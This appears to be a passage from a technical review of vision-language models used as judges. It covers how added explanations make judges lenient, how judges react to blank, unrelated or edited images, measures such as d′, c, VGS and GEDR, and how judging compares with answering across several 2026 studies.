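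- d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)
- c = ½ [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% gives 0, 16% gives about −1 and 84% gives about +1.

Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two curves. It is zero if the judge rejects wrong and correct answers equally often, and it rises as the judge gets better at telling them apart. The criterion, c, describes the cut-off and is zero when the judge rejects wrong answers as often as it accepts correct ones. A negative value means the judge leans towards accepting.

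The averages for no explanation and for a chain of thought give:

| | z(CRR) | z(IRR) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.19 | −0.73 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Chain of thought | −0.57 | −1.19 | 0.63 | −0.88 |

By this calculation, the judges became much more lenient and only slightly better at telling the answers apart. The shift in the criterion, c, accounts for nearly all of the change. If c had moved to −0.88 while d′ stayed at 0.54, CRR would have been about 27% and IRR about 13%, close to the observed 28.6% and 11.7%.

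Cai and colleagues calculate c and d′ for each judge and then average the changes. Because z is nonlinear, this gives slightly different results from calculating them from the average rates. The mean change in c is −0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.36, and the mean change in d′ is +0.09, with an interval from −0.10 to +0.31. The shift towards acceptance is well established, but the small gain in discriminability could be chance. Individual judges can still gain or lose discriminability. For Gemma 3 27B, d′ rose by 0.66 with a chain of thought, which suggests that the reasoning helped it recognise correct answers.

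Comparing d′ and c with and without an explanation can show whether adding the explanation changed the judge's discrimination, its leniency or both. However, a low d′ is only an approximate sign of misreading, and a low c is only an approximate sign of following the text. A judge that reads images perfectly but grades carelessly will also have a low d′. If supporting text swayed a judge only when the answer was wrong, d′ would fall along with c.

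Without any explanation, d′ was 0.54, so even the best cut-off would give the right verdict on only about 61% of an evenly divided set. Making these judges resistant to persuasive text would not have made them good judges, because they were already poor at telling the answers apart.

The added leniency would badly distort a published benchmark score but hardly change the quality of filtered training data. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 of the 180 questions correctly, or 46.7%. Using the average rates, a benchmark that counted accepted answers as correct would have given it about 66% without explanations and 79% with chains of thought. If someone had used the same verdicts to filter training data, wrong answers would have made up about 46% of the accepted material without explanations and 48% with them, so the data would have been poor either way.

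An audit that reports only the overall accuracy of the verdicts could miss this shift. Accuracy averaged 58.3% without explanations and about 56.5% with them, because the judges accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

### Written rationales and medical scans

*Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) runs a related test on images from 12,500 cancer examinations. The examinations combine PET, which shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body, with CT, which shows the anatomy. A model has to decide whether a statement is consistent with an image. The false statements put an organ in the wrong region, wrongly report the presence or absence of an abnormality, give the wrong measurement or name the wrong disease.

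The researchers then attached a rationale to the statement, written by either a language model or a clinician and intended to be plausible but wrong. Each cell below gives precision (the share of flagged statements that were false), recall (which again corresponds to CRR) and F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Model | No rationale | Language model's rationale | Clinician's rationale |
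|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Flamingo | 0.49 / 0.84 / 0.62 | 0.20 / 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.43 / 0.76 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 / 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.51 / 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.48 / 0.70 / 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 / 0.96 / 0.66 | 0.53 / 0.98 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.74 / 0.57 |
| MedM-VL 3D | 0.48 / 0.90 / 0.63 | 0.47 / 0.86 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.72 / 0.53 |
| MedM-VL 2D | 0.38 / 0.60 / 0.46 | 0.36 / 0.57 / 0.45 | 0.37 / 0.58 / 0.45 |

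The effect varied by model and by who wrote the rationale. With a language model's rationales, both Gemini models flagged slightly more of the false statements, while Med-Flamingo fell from flagging 84% of them to 24%. Clinicians' rationales reduced the share flagged by 18 to 22 percentage points for both Gemini models and MedM-VL 3D. MedM-VL 2D hardly changed with either kind of rationale.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that clinicians' rationales were more harmful than the language model's because they resemble the medical reports that models encountered in training. This explanation fits three of the five models, but not Med-Flamingo, which did much worse with the language model's text, or MedM-VL 2D, which did equally badly with both. The study doesn't separate writing style from content, so the clinicians' rationales may instead have been more harmful because they gave more specific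 reasons.

Even without a rationale, the models showed little or no ability to tell true statements from false ones. At least half of the statements are false at every stage of the dataset, so flagging statements at random would give a precision of at least 0.50. No model exceeded 0.53. A model that flagged every statement in an evenly divided set would have an F1 of 0.67, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's best result.

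If half the statements were false, Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures imply that it flagged about 88% of both the true and the false statements. With a clinician's rationale, it would have flagged about 76% of the true statements and 70% of the false ones. Most of the fall in recall would then come from a shift towards acceptance, as in JUPE, rather than from a lost ability to check the scan. For the models tested, the rationales mattered less than the models' failure to read the images. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read such scans better.

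### Running the tests on a judge

A developer can combine the direct question with a planted-error test, but the question's wording can affect the judge's answer. "Are the apples red?" contains the false claim and may prompt the judge to agree, so "What colour are the apples?" is a better question. Invented objects are harder to ask about neutrally, because "Is there a napkin on the table?" suggests that there might be one. Mixing in questions about objects that really are on the table shows whether the judge answers "yes" too readily.

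The direct question should also go in a separate call without the candidate answer, which could otherwise influence the reply. Asking it several times, with the options reordered or the wording changed, makes lucky guesses less likely to pass for correct readings.

Suppose the developer plants one error in each of 200 answers and the judge misses 70 of them. The developer asks the judge about every altered detail three times and counts a detail as correctly read only if all three replies are right.

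| Altered detail | Number | Missed errors | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly read | 150 | 36 | 24% |
| Not correctly read | 50 | 34 | 68% |

The two causes account for almost equal numbers of missed errors, but the judge is nearly three times as likely to miss an error when it can't read the detail. If the judge could read all 200 details and still missed 24% of the errors, it would miss 48. If its vision stayed the same but it always acted on what it had read correctly, it would miss 34. In this example, getting the judge to use its own reading would therefore help more than improving its vision.

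When candidate answers come with explanations, the developer should also have the judge grade a set of correct and wrong answers with and without the explanations, and calculate d′ and c for each condition. If c falls and d′ stays about the same, the explanations are making the judge more lenient without helping it tell correct answers from wrong ones. If only the final answer matters, the simplest solution is to remove the explanation before the judge sees it. If the judge has to grade the reasoning too, the explanation must stay, and the judge needs another way to check the claims against the image.

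## Testing whether the verdict depends on the image

Attaching an explanation to an answer shows how much text can affect a verdict. To measure the image's effect, a tester keeps the question and the candidate answer fixed and changes only the picture. The change can be crude, like replacing the photograph with a black rectangle, or precise, like recolouring the apples so that a false answer becomes true. Crude changes are much easier to make but reveal less about how the judge reads an image.

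| Change to the image | Candidate answer | What a sound judge does | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | "Three green apples" (correct) | Stops accepting the answer | Whether the judge uses the picture's content or only notices that there is a picture |
| Unrelated image, such as elephants | "Three green apples" (correct) | Stops accepting the answer | Whether the judge reads details, because the overall scene gives the mismatch away |
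| Harmless re-encoding, such as saving the file again | Either answer | Keeps its verdict | Whether the judge uses the image at all, because a judge that ignores it is perfectly stable |
| Apples recoloured red | "Three red apples" (false until the edit) | Switches from reject to accept | Why the verdict stayed the same, if it did |

### Black and missing images

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models as judges on 1,804 samples. The images came from 29 benchmarks and included photographs, charts, tables and screenshots. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three questions for each image, and human annotators chose the best one and rejected any that didn't require the image. Three smaller models wrote the answers. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after one of nine changes to the question or the image.

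Some of the changes should lower the score. For these, Lee and colleagues calculate

bias deviation = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1),

where y is the original score and ŷ the new one. A fall from 9 to 7 gives 2/8, or 0.25, and a fall to the lowest score gives 1. Other changes should make no difference, and for these they calculate

bias conformity = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y),

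which is 1 for a perfectly stable judge. High values are good on both measures. Each change has about 200 samples.

| Judge | Black image (deviation) | Unrelated image (deviation) | Unrelated question (deviation) | Visual transformation (conformity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 | 0.889 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.842 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.423 | 0.760 | 0.997 | 0.864 |
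| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.986 | 0.822 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 | 0.867 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.989 | 0.931 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.992 | 0.887 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.976 | 0.835 |

For an answer that originally scored 9, these figures correspond to a drop, when the image turned black, of about 7 points for Gemini-3-Pro, 1.5 points for GPT-5.1 and less than half a point for GPT-4.1 mini. These models are no longer the newest, so the results are more useful for showing how widely judges differ than for choosing a judge now.

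In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the question calls for a calculation with figures that appear only in the image. The judge gave positive feedback on the answer's reasoning and its relevance to the image when the image was included. Without the image, it still gave a good score because the calculation was sound. It did not check where the figures came from, and its feedback no longer mentioned relevance to the image.

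A judge forced to give a number may look worse than it is, because no score is right when the evidence is missing. Lee and colleagues tested this by letting three judges reply "N/A". GPT-5 mini did so for only 8.8% of the black images, and its bias deviation on the rest was 0.12, hardly different from before. It was able to decline to grade, though, since it replied "N/A" 87.3% of the time when the question was missing as well.

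*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with no image at all. Its test set, Phantom-0, contains 200 questions about a picture, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, with no picture attached. The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions of the kind common in evaluation prompts, most of the models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

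These models were answering questions rather than grading, but a judge's prompt also contains many instructions written as if an image is present. If an upload fails, the judge may well return a verdict and explanation that look normal. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions written with and without an image, so reading the explanations won't reveal the failure. Besides checking that every call included the image, a developer can deliberately omit it from a few calls to see whether the judge reports that it is missing.

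Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. The researchers stress that accuracy without images was always larger than the accuracy the images added, but part of the accuracy without images comes from lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, which they describe as having four options per question, random choice would give 25%. GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% correctly without images and 76.0% with them, so it was 23 points above chance without the images, and the images added another 28.

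Their remedy is to remove every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image, which left only 23% to 26% of three benchmarks. A developer could build a test set for judges in the same way, but lucky guesses would remove even more good questions. Three models guessing at random among four options would together remove 58% of them, and three judges guessing "accept" or "reject" would remove 88%. Repeating each call wouldn't help with a judge that always accepts, because that judge would still remove every correct answer from the set. Pairs of correct and false answers are safer, because a judge that never sees the image can get both right only by using the text or by chance.

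### Unrelated images

Replacing the image with an unrelated one tests whether the judge notices, at least roughly, what the image shows. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, judges did better on this test than with black images, with an average deviation of 0.516, and far better still when the researchers replaced the question instead, with 0.976. GPT-5.1 checks answers much more carefully against the question than against the image. It gave the lowest possible score every time the question didn't match the answer, but took off only about 30% of the available points when the image didn't match.

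A judge can recognise that a picture is unrelated to the question and still leave its score unchanged. In another example from Lee and colleagues, the image was a financial report from a Missouri programme against hunger. The question required adding amounts from a note at the bottom of the page and comparing the sum with the total budget. When they replaced the report with a picture of elephants, the judge recognised that the picture was unrelated, wrote that the missing reference image didn't affect the task, and approved the answer because it was internally consistent.

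Khanbayov and Kurban also tried both kinds of replacement, but in some of their results the blank image had the larger effect. Their four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it came from a different item. For Claude-Sonnet-4.5, the figures were 90% and 33%, but Lee and colleagues found that the same model reacted much more strongly to unrelated images (0.905) than to black ones (0.556).

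One study counts changed verdicts and the other averages the fall in scores, but the choice of replacement images probably matters more. Lee and colleagues drew unrelated images from a varied collection, so a financial report could be replaced by a picture of elephants. If Khanbayov and Kurban took theirs from the same dataset, a chart would be replaced by another chart. On ScienceQA, where they used maps of the United States with one state highlighted, such a swap would change only which state is highlighted, and noticing that takes nearly as much care as finding a planted error.

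Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that a judge that reacts strongly to a blank image but weakly to a wrong one is responding to the presence of a picture, not its content. This fits their data on Claude-Sonnet-4.5, but Lee and colleagues' results show that the model does respond to content when the replacement differs enough from the original. Developers who run this test should therefore include similar replacements, such as one bowl of fruit for another, as well as very different ones.

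### Harmless changes

Verdicts also change without any relevant change to the image, so every test in this section needs a control. Khanbayov and Kurban re-encoded each image without changing its content. On average, this changed 3.8% of verdicts, compared with 41.0% for edits that reversed the correct verdict. The judges in their study were clearly responding to more than the change in the file.

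Lee and colleagues made much heavier changes, combining one geometric change with seven to nine adjustments to colour, contrast, sharpness and similar properties. The average conformity of 0.835 amounts to a shift of about 1.3 points for an answer that first scored 9. But the geometric changes include mirroring the image and turning it upside down, which may change which answers are correct. In a mirrored photograph of the apples, the knife would be on the right of the bowl, and a judge would be correct to reject an answer that put it on the left.

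Even so, the transformations give a rough idea of how much of a reaction to a black image is noise. GPT-4.1 mini's conformity of 0.887 means that its scores moved by 11.3% of the possible range on average. If half of that movement was downward, the transformations alone would produce a deviation of about 0.06. The black image produced 0.049. For this judge, losing the picture may have mattered no more than having it tinted and tilted. (The comparison is approximate, because the samples differ and the two formulas divide by the same number only for original scores of 6 and above.)

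Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, test a different kind of harmless change by giving the judge the same frames either as a single storyboard or as separate images. The frames show a computer-controlled character moving through a simple grid world, where it may have to open doors in the right order or avoid hazards. The judge decides whether the character completed its task. The simulator records what happened, so the correct verdict is known.

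| Judge | Successful runs accepted, storyboard | Successful runs accepted, separate images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 6% |

The evidence that the layout caused the large swings for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash is weak. Most of the percentages are multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests about 18 runs per judge. Zhang and colleagues also note that the prompt wording and run conditions differed between the two layouts. On average, their ten judges accepted a successful run and rejected its failed counterpart in 16.3% of pairs with storyboards and 33.7% with separate images, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). Zhang and colleagues also tried changes in frame order, visual noise and style, and none of the 180 comparisons was significant after correction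 for the number of tests.

Their paper gives stronger evidence that stable verdicts alone don't show that a judge is reliable. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict in both layouts every time, but only because it called nearly every run a failure. In a larger test of 432 pairs, where it had a reference to help it, it judged both runs correctly in 32% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

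Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 a record of the simulator's state in place of the pictures. On 98 pairs, the share with both verdicts right rose from 46.9% to 76.5%. Misreading the pictures, or failing to work out the goal from them, seems to account for many of its errors in this setting. Judging grid worlds is very different from judging answers about photographs, so the study doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how often verdicts will change there, but it gives developers a reason to test different layouts when a judge receives several images.

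### Editing the image so that a false answer becomes true

The most precise test keeps a false answer fixed and edits the image to make the answer true. For example, a judge should reject "three red apples" when the image shows three green apples, and accept it once the apples have been edited to red. Because the answer stays the same, a change in verdict can't be due to its fluency, confident tone or extra detail.

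Khanbayov and Kurban turn this test into a number called the Verdict Grounding Score (VGS). They use short reasoning traces about charts, maps and other images, but the apples can stand in for them. Let x be the original photograph, x⁺ the re-encoded copy and x̃ the edited one. Let f be the false answer ("three red apples"), t the true one ("three green apples"), and J the judge's verdict or score. Then

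VGS = Pr[J(x̃, f) ≠ J(x, f)] − Pr[J(x⁺, f) ≠ J(x, f)].

The first term is the share of verdicts that change after the edit, and the second is the share that change after a harmless re-encoding. A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and a judge whose verdict always follows the truth scores 1. VGS measures dependence on the image rather than accuracy, so a judge that always gave the opposite of the right verdict would also score 1.

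A judge might also react to traces left by the editing software. To check this, Khanbayov and Kurban used the same software to edit a part of the image that didn't matter to the verdict, and subtracted the judge's reaction to that edit instead. For their eight older judges, VGS changed by only 0.025 on average.

### Why a judge that reads the image can score low

If the recolouring is so faint that the judge still sees green apples, the judge will keep rejecting "three red apples", just as it would if it ignored the photograph. A verdict can respond to an edit only if the edit changes the judge's reading of the image, so VGS can't be higher than the share of edits that do so. Khanbayov and Kurban call this the perceptibility confound. Someone who takes a low VGS to mean that the judge ignores images may discard a judge that reads them reasonably well.

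They therefore add a second measure, the grounded-error detection rate (GEDR), which uses only the original photograph:

GEDR = Pr[J(x, t) > J(x, f)].

A planted-error test measures GEDR, the share of cases in which the judge scores the true answer higher than the false one. If the two answers are equally plausible as text, a judge that can't see the image will prefer the true one at most half the time. So a GEDR reliably above 50% is evidence that the judge uses the image, even if its VGS is low.

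Together, the two measures can also give an estimate of how many edits the judge did not detect. Let π₁ be the share of original images on which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, and let π₂ be the same share for edited images.

1. On the original photograph, the judge prefers the true answer exactly when it reads the apples as green. So GEDR = π₁.
2. The judge rejects "three red apples" at first, because it doesn't see red. After the edit, it switches to accepting exactly when it reads the apples as red. So the share of verdicts that change is π₂.
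3. Subtracting the changes under re-encoding gives VGS = π₂ − (verdict change under re-encoding).
4. Therefore π₁ − π₂, the edit-miss rate, is

edit-miss rate = (GEDR − VGS) − verdict change under re-encoding.

The term "edit-miss rate" is slightly misleading, because the formula gives a net figure. A judge that misread 20% of details only after the edit and another 6% only before it would have the same 14% rate as one that simply missed 14% of the edits.

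### Gemini-3.5-Flash and Llama-3.2-Vision

Gemini-3.5-Flash, the most recent of the nine judges in the main audit, had an average GEDR of 0.87 and a VGS of 0.70. The gap is 0.17. Re-encoding changed about 3% of its verdicts, which leaves

(0.87 − 0.70) − 0.03 = 0.14.

By this estimate, the judge read the relevant detail correctly in 87% of original images and 73% of edited ones. Its results on one dataset, HallusionBench, show why the second measure is useful. Its GEDR there was 0.94, although its VGS of 0.55 might suggest that it ignored nearly half the images.

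Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA is the extreme case. It preferred the true answer on all 22 maps, for a GEDR of 1.00, but its VGS was 0.00 and re-encoding never changed its verdict. The identity gives

(1.00 − 0.00) − 0.00 = 1.00,

so the judge appears to have read every original map and missed every edit. Khanbayov and Kurban present this as the clearest false alarm in their audit, since VGS alone would have led someone to retire a judge that detects every error.

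Khanbayov and Kurban's own follow-up makes the case less clear. The judge's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10 after the edits, but individual scores rarely crossed the threshold between accept and reject. The judge therefore did respond to the edits, and the edit-miss rate of 1.00 comes largely from turning scores into verdicts. Khanbayov and Kurban also asked the judge directly for the detail in each image, and it answered correctly only about 14% of the time, 0.86 below its GEDR of 1.00. The threshold can't explain this gap, because neither figure depends on it. The judge may have had trouble with the direct question, or something in the text may have helped it prefer the true answers.

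Anyone who uses this judge to accept or reject single answers still has reason to worry. Its verdicts on these 22 items were the same with the original map, the edited map, a blank image and a map from another item. VGS was right that these verdicts didn't depend on the map, although the judge's scores could be useful for ranking two answers about the same map.

### Assumptions and samples

The identity depends on assumptions that a developer should check before using it:

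- The image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading matches the claim in the answer. Llama-3.2-Vision's thresholded scores break this. So do three of the four judges given the direct questions on MathVista, which scored correct "yes" answers at about 7 to 9 and equally correct "no" answers at about 3 to 5.
- The true and false answers are equally plausible without the image. This was hard to achieve on ScienceQA, where judges could at first reject the false capital because it wasn't among the question's options. After two rounds of repairs, text-only judges still preferred the true answer in 36% to 64% of cases, a range that small samples could produce by chance.
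- The judge never misreads the original detail as the planted one. With only two possible values, every misreading does exactly that, so the identity doesn't hold in this form for HallusionBench or MathVista.
- Any randomness in the judge is the same for every version of an image. Khanbayov and Kurban couldn't verify this for the proprietary judges, and they ran no condition twice.

The samples are also small. ChartQA has 100 items, HallusionBench 104, ScienceQA 22 and MathVista 16, and the averages for Gemini-3.5-Flash weight all four equally. Only ChartQA has both a reasonable number of items and more than two possible values. On ChartQA, Gemini-3.5-Flash had a GEDR of 0.72, a VGS of 0.61 and an edit-miss rate of 0.11. The rates for the other judges ranged from about zero for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 0.48 for Llama-3.2-Vision.

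Eight of the nine judges were a generation old when the paper appeared. Khanbayov and Kurban later tested one more, Qwen3-VL-8B, after predicting in writing that its VGS would be no higher than its GEDR. The prediction held on all four datasets, but this is only modest confirmation because the judge did poorly on both measures for ChartQA, with a VGS of 0.04 and a GEDR of 0.21.

Ordinary photographs are missing. Khanbayov and Kurban tried to recolour objects in a set of them, but dropped the dataset because human reviewers considered only 70% of the edits valid, even after seven rounds of improvements. In 16 of the 30 failures, people couldn't see the change. Anyone who recolours apples for this test should have people check the edits first.

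### Do judges barely look at the image?

Serious evidence supports the claim. According to Khanbayov and Kurban, Zou and colleagues found that giving judges the image raised their accuracy on VL-RewardBench by less than 5%. Judges also favour informative answers and are more likely to accept wrong ones that come with a plausible explanation. Lee and colleagues report that many judges still give an answer most of its original score when the image is replaced with a black or unrelated one.

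Khanbayov and Kurban reply that their judges do read the image. GEDR was above 50% in 27 of the 36 judge-dataset combinations, including 15 of the 18 on ChartQA and HallusionBench. They count six combinations with a VGS below 0.20 and a GEDR above 50% as certified false alarms.

In four of those six, GEDR was between 51% and 58%, which is within sampling error of 50%. The comparison would be more favourable if the judge often gave both answers the same score, because an image-blind judge would then prefer the true answer less than half the time. As published, only Claude-Sonnet-4.5 on HallusionBench (71%) and Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA (100%) are clearly above the threshold, and the Llama result has the problems described above.

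The reply is also narrower than it first appears, because it counts an edit as missed whenever the edit doesn't change the reading that the verdict uses. This includes cases where the judge couldn't detect the change and cases where it detected the change but relied on its expectations instead, which is the failure critics have in mind. If poor visibility were the main cause, larger edits should change more verdicts. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this with 511 edited charts in which a bar's value changed by different amounts. For three of the four judges, larger edits did not change more verdicts.

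On ChartQA and HallusionBench, the median judge read the edited detail only 54% as often as the original one. Most judges use the image to some extent, but many often fail to change a verdict when the image warrants it, which is a serious fault for anyone relying on the verdicts. The claim that judges barely look at the image is still too strong in general, and it is wrong for the best judges in Lee and colleagues' tests.

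A developer who has already run a planted-error test with separate scores can calculate GEDR from the results, and can add edited images if GEDR is hard to interpret. Neither measure replaces testing the judge on the task it will do. When Khanbayov and Kurban had eight judges choose the best of several answers about charts, the share of visually wrong choices ranged from 11% to 71%, and neither VGS nor GEDR reliably predicted it. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 made the fewest visually wrong choices, though its GEDR on ChartQA was the lowest of the eight, at 0.21.

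## Comparing the judge with the models it grades

A developer who uses one vision-language model to catch another's hallucinations assumes that the judge hallucinates less than the model it grades. If the two are the same model or closely related, the developer assumes that a model reads images more reliably when it judges than when it answers.

Checking an answer may be easier than producing one, because a candidate answer gives the judge something specific to check. "Is there a knife to the left of the bowl?" is an easier question than "What is on the table?" But the answer may also contain a false claim that the judge accepts. Researchers have the same disagreement about text. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of language models without images, reports that work on self-correcting models usually assumes that checking is easier than producing. It also cites one study that found no such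 advantage on a set of factual questions, and another with cases where models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

### A fair comparison

To find out, a tester needs the same model and the same images in both roles:

1. The model answers a question about each image and explains its answer.
2. In separate calls, it judges answers to the same questions by a model from another family. About half of these answers are correct.
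3. Image resolution, reasoning setting and length limit stay the same throughout.
4. People label every statement about the images, as in an audit of a judge's explanations, without knowing which role produced it.

Restating the judge's endorsements as plain claims, as in that audit, also helps to hide the role.

Only the judge can make repeated errors, since the answering model has no candidate answer to copy. The judge also copies true statements, which lowers its error rate even if it never looks at the image. Both kinds of copied statement therefore need a separate count:

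- own-error rate = the model's own false statements / all of its own statements
- repetition rate = repeated errors / false statements in the candidate answers

For the judge, "own" statements are those it doesn't take over from the candidate answer, so its own false statements are invented details and false denials. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Answering | Judging |
|---|---|---|
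| All statements about the images | 800 | 800 |
| False | 64 (8.0%) | 50 (6.3%) |
| Taken over from the candidate answer | 0 | 500, of which 20 false |
| The model's own statements | 800 | 300 |
| Own statements that are false | 64 (8.0%) | 30 (10.0%) |

The model seems to hallucinate less as a judge only because it repeats so many true statements from the candidate answers. The statements it adds are false more often. If the candidate answers contained 100 false statements, it would have repeated 20% of them.

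Even these own-error rates may not be fully comparable, because a judge tends to write about disputed details, which are harder to read. A tester can instead compare the two roles only on a fixed list of details that people chose for each image beforehand.

A third condition would separate the effect of grading from the effect of the false claim. The model answers a question that contains the claim, such as "Someone said the apples are red. What colour are they?" If it does as badly as it does when judging, the claim is the likely cause, and any prompt containing it would cause similar errors.

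None of the studies discussed below makes this comparison in full. The closest either compare final answers with verdicts or check only whether single objects are present.

### Why raw accuracies mislead

Cai and colleagues tested their 14 models at both answering and judging, and at face value the models were better at judging. On the main set of 180 questions, they answered 52.1% correctly on average. As judges of GPT-5.4 mini's answers, without explanations, they gave the right verdict 58.3% of the time.

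But guessing helps a judge more than it helps a model answering the questions. Random verdicts are right half the time, and a judge that rejected everything would score 53.3%, because 96 of the 180 answers were wrong. Cai and colleagues also list 50% as the random baseline for answering, which seems too high. One of their questions is which of several countries on a chart ended with the second-lowest GDP per capita, and a guess would rarely be right.

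A common correction is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. For the verdicts, with chance at 50%, it gives 0.17. If guessing would answer 25% of the questions correctly, the corrected score for answering is 0.36, and the models now look much better at answering. The 25% is only an assumption, since the true level depends on the mix of open, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

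The choice of questions also favours one role. Cai and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.4 got wrong with extended thinking. In the test, where judges ran at the lowest reasoning setting available, GPT-5.4 answered 58.9% of the remaining questions correctly. Some of its original successes may have been lucky, but this drop of about 41 points, for the same model in the same role, is far larger than the 6-point gap between the roles. A comparison that allowed more reasoning in one role than in the other could therefore widen or reverse that gap.

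An average can also hide the fact that some models score higher at answering than at judging, while others do the reverse. Gemini 3 Flash answered 73.9% of the questions correctly, but its published rejection rates imply that only about 65% of its verdicts were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 65.0% correctly, and about 75% of its verdicts were right. Someone who chose between the two by their answering scores would have picked the less accurate judge.

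### Easy questions with deliberately wrong answers

A second set by Cai and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison, because most of the models could answer its questions. The researchers chose 70 questions that at least three of four screening models had answered correctly. GPT-5.4 mini then wrote a plausible but wrong answer to each, with a persuasive explanation. The table shows the average for all 14 judges and the results for five of them.

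| Judge | Questions answered correctly | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected, with a persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 86% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94% | 74% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| Average of all 14 | 93.2% | 84% | 77% |

The judges answered about 7% of the questions incorrectly, so a judge that rejected every answer that differed from its own would reject at least 93.2% of these wrong answers. The real judges accepted 16% of them. In at least 9% of cases, then, a judge accepted a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly. When the wrong answer came with a persuasive explanation, this rose to at least 16%. The clearest case is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which answered every question correctly but still accepted about one wrong answer in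 seven.

This is good evidence that judging can introduce errors that the same model doesn't make when it answers, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in general. The researchers chose questions that were easy to answer, not necessarily easy to judge, and three of the four models used to screen them were also judges. The set also contains no correct answers, so a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

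The differences between judges are uncertain too. The published percentages fit 66 questions better than 70. With so few questions, each judge's rejection rate could be off by about 9 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's small advantage as a judge amounts to one question. The judges replied with a single letter, so the results can't be used to measure how often they made false statements about the images.

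### Asking a model about objects it has mentioned

Another way to compare the roles is to have a model describe an image and then ask it about the objects in its own description. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for objects that weren't in the image. In one example, a model mentioned a clock in its caption but correctly answered no when asked whether the image contained one.

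When the researchers deleted the invented objects that the model denied, the share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and invented objects fell from 14.3% to 9.3% of all objects mentioned. The second drop implies that the model denied only about 39% of its invented objects and confirmed the other 61%, although the paper presents the results as evidence of an underused ability to check.

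The method also doesn't penalize a model for denying real objects, because its questions cover only invented ones. In *VOPE*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models about both real and invented objects. They wanted to assess story writing, where mentioning an absent object isn't an error if the model correctly identifies it as absent, but they also report results for ordinary captions.

Their three rates for captions are enough to calculate a CRR and an IRR. Let e be the share of mentioned objects that the model later denies, d the share of confirmed objects that are absent, and i the share of denied objects that are present. Then

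- CRR = e(1 − i) / [e(1 − i) + (1 − e)d]
- IRR = ei / [ei + (1 − e)(1 − d)]

Here CRR is the share of absent objects that the model reports as absent when asked, and IRR is the share of present objects that it reports as absent.

| Model | Mentioned objects that are absent | Absent objects denied (CRR) | Present objects denied (IRR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 15% | 58% | 8% |
| InternVL2.5 | 18% | 44% | 6% |
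| LLaVA 1.5 | 29% | 37% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 33% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 15% | 19% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 16% | 17% | 1% |

The models rarely denied real objects, but most confirmed more than half of the objects they had invented. Removing everything a model denied would still reduce the share of absent objects in its captions, from 15% to 7% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 12% to 8% for GPT-4o.

Part of this apparent advantage for checking may be chance. A model that invents a napkin in one caption out of ten will probably not repeat the mistake the next time, whether it is checking or writing another caption. A fairer test would also have each model write a second caption and count how many of the invented objects reappear. Answering a question about a named object is also much easier than grading a whole answer. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

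A judge that makes many mistakes can still help the answering model. In *When to Rethink* (2026), a separate judge replied yes or no to each answer, and a "no" made the answering model think again. This improved accuracy across several models and benchmarks. The improvement could have come from the judge identifying wrong answers better than chance, from the instruction to think again, or from both. The benefit depended on how well the judge could reason about images.

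### Right answers from false descriptions

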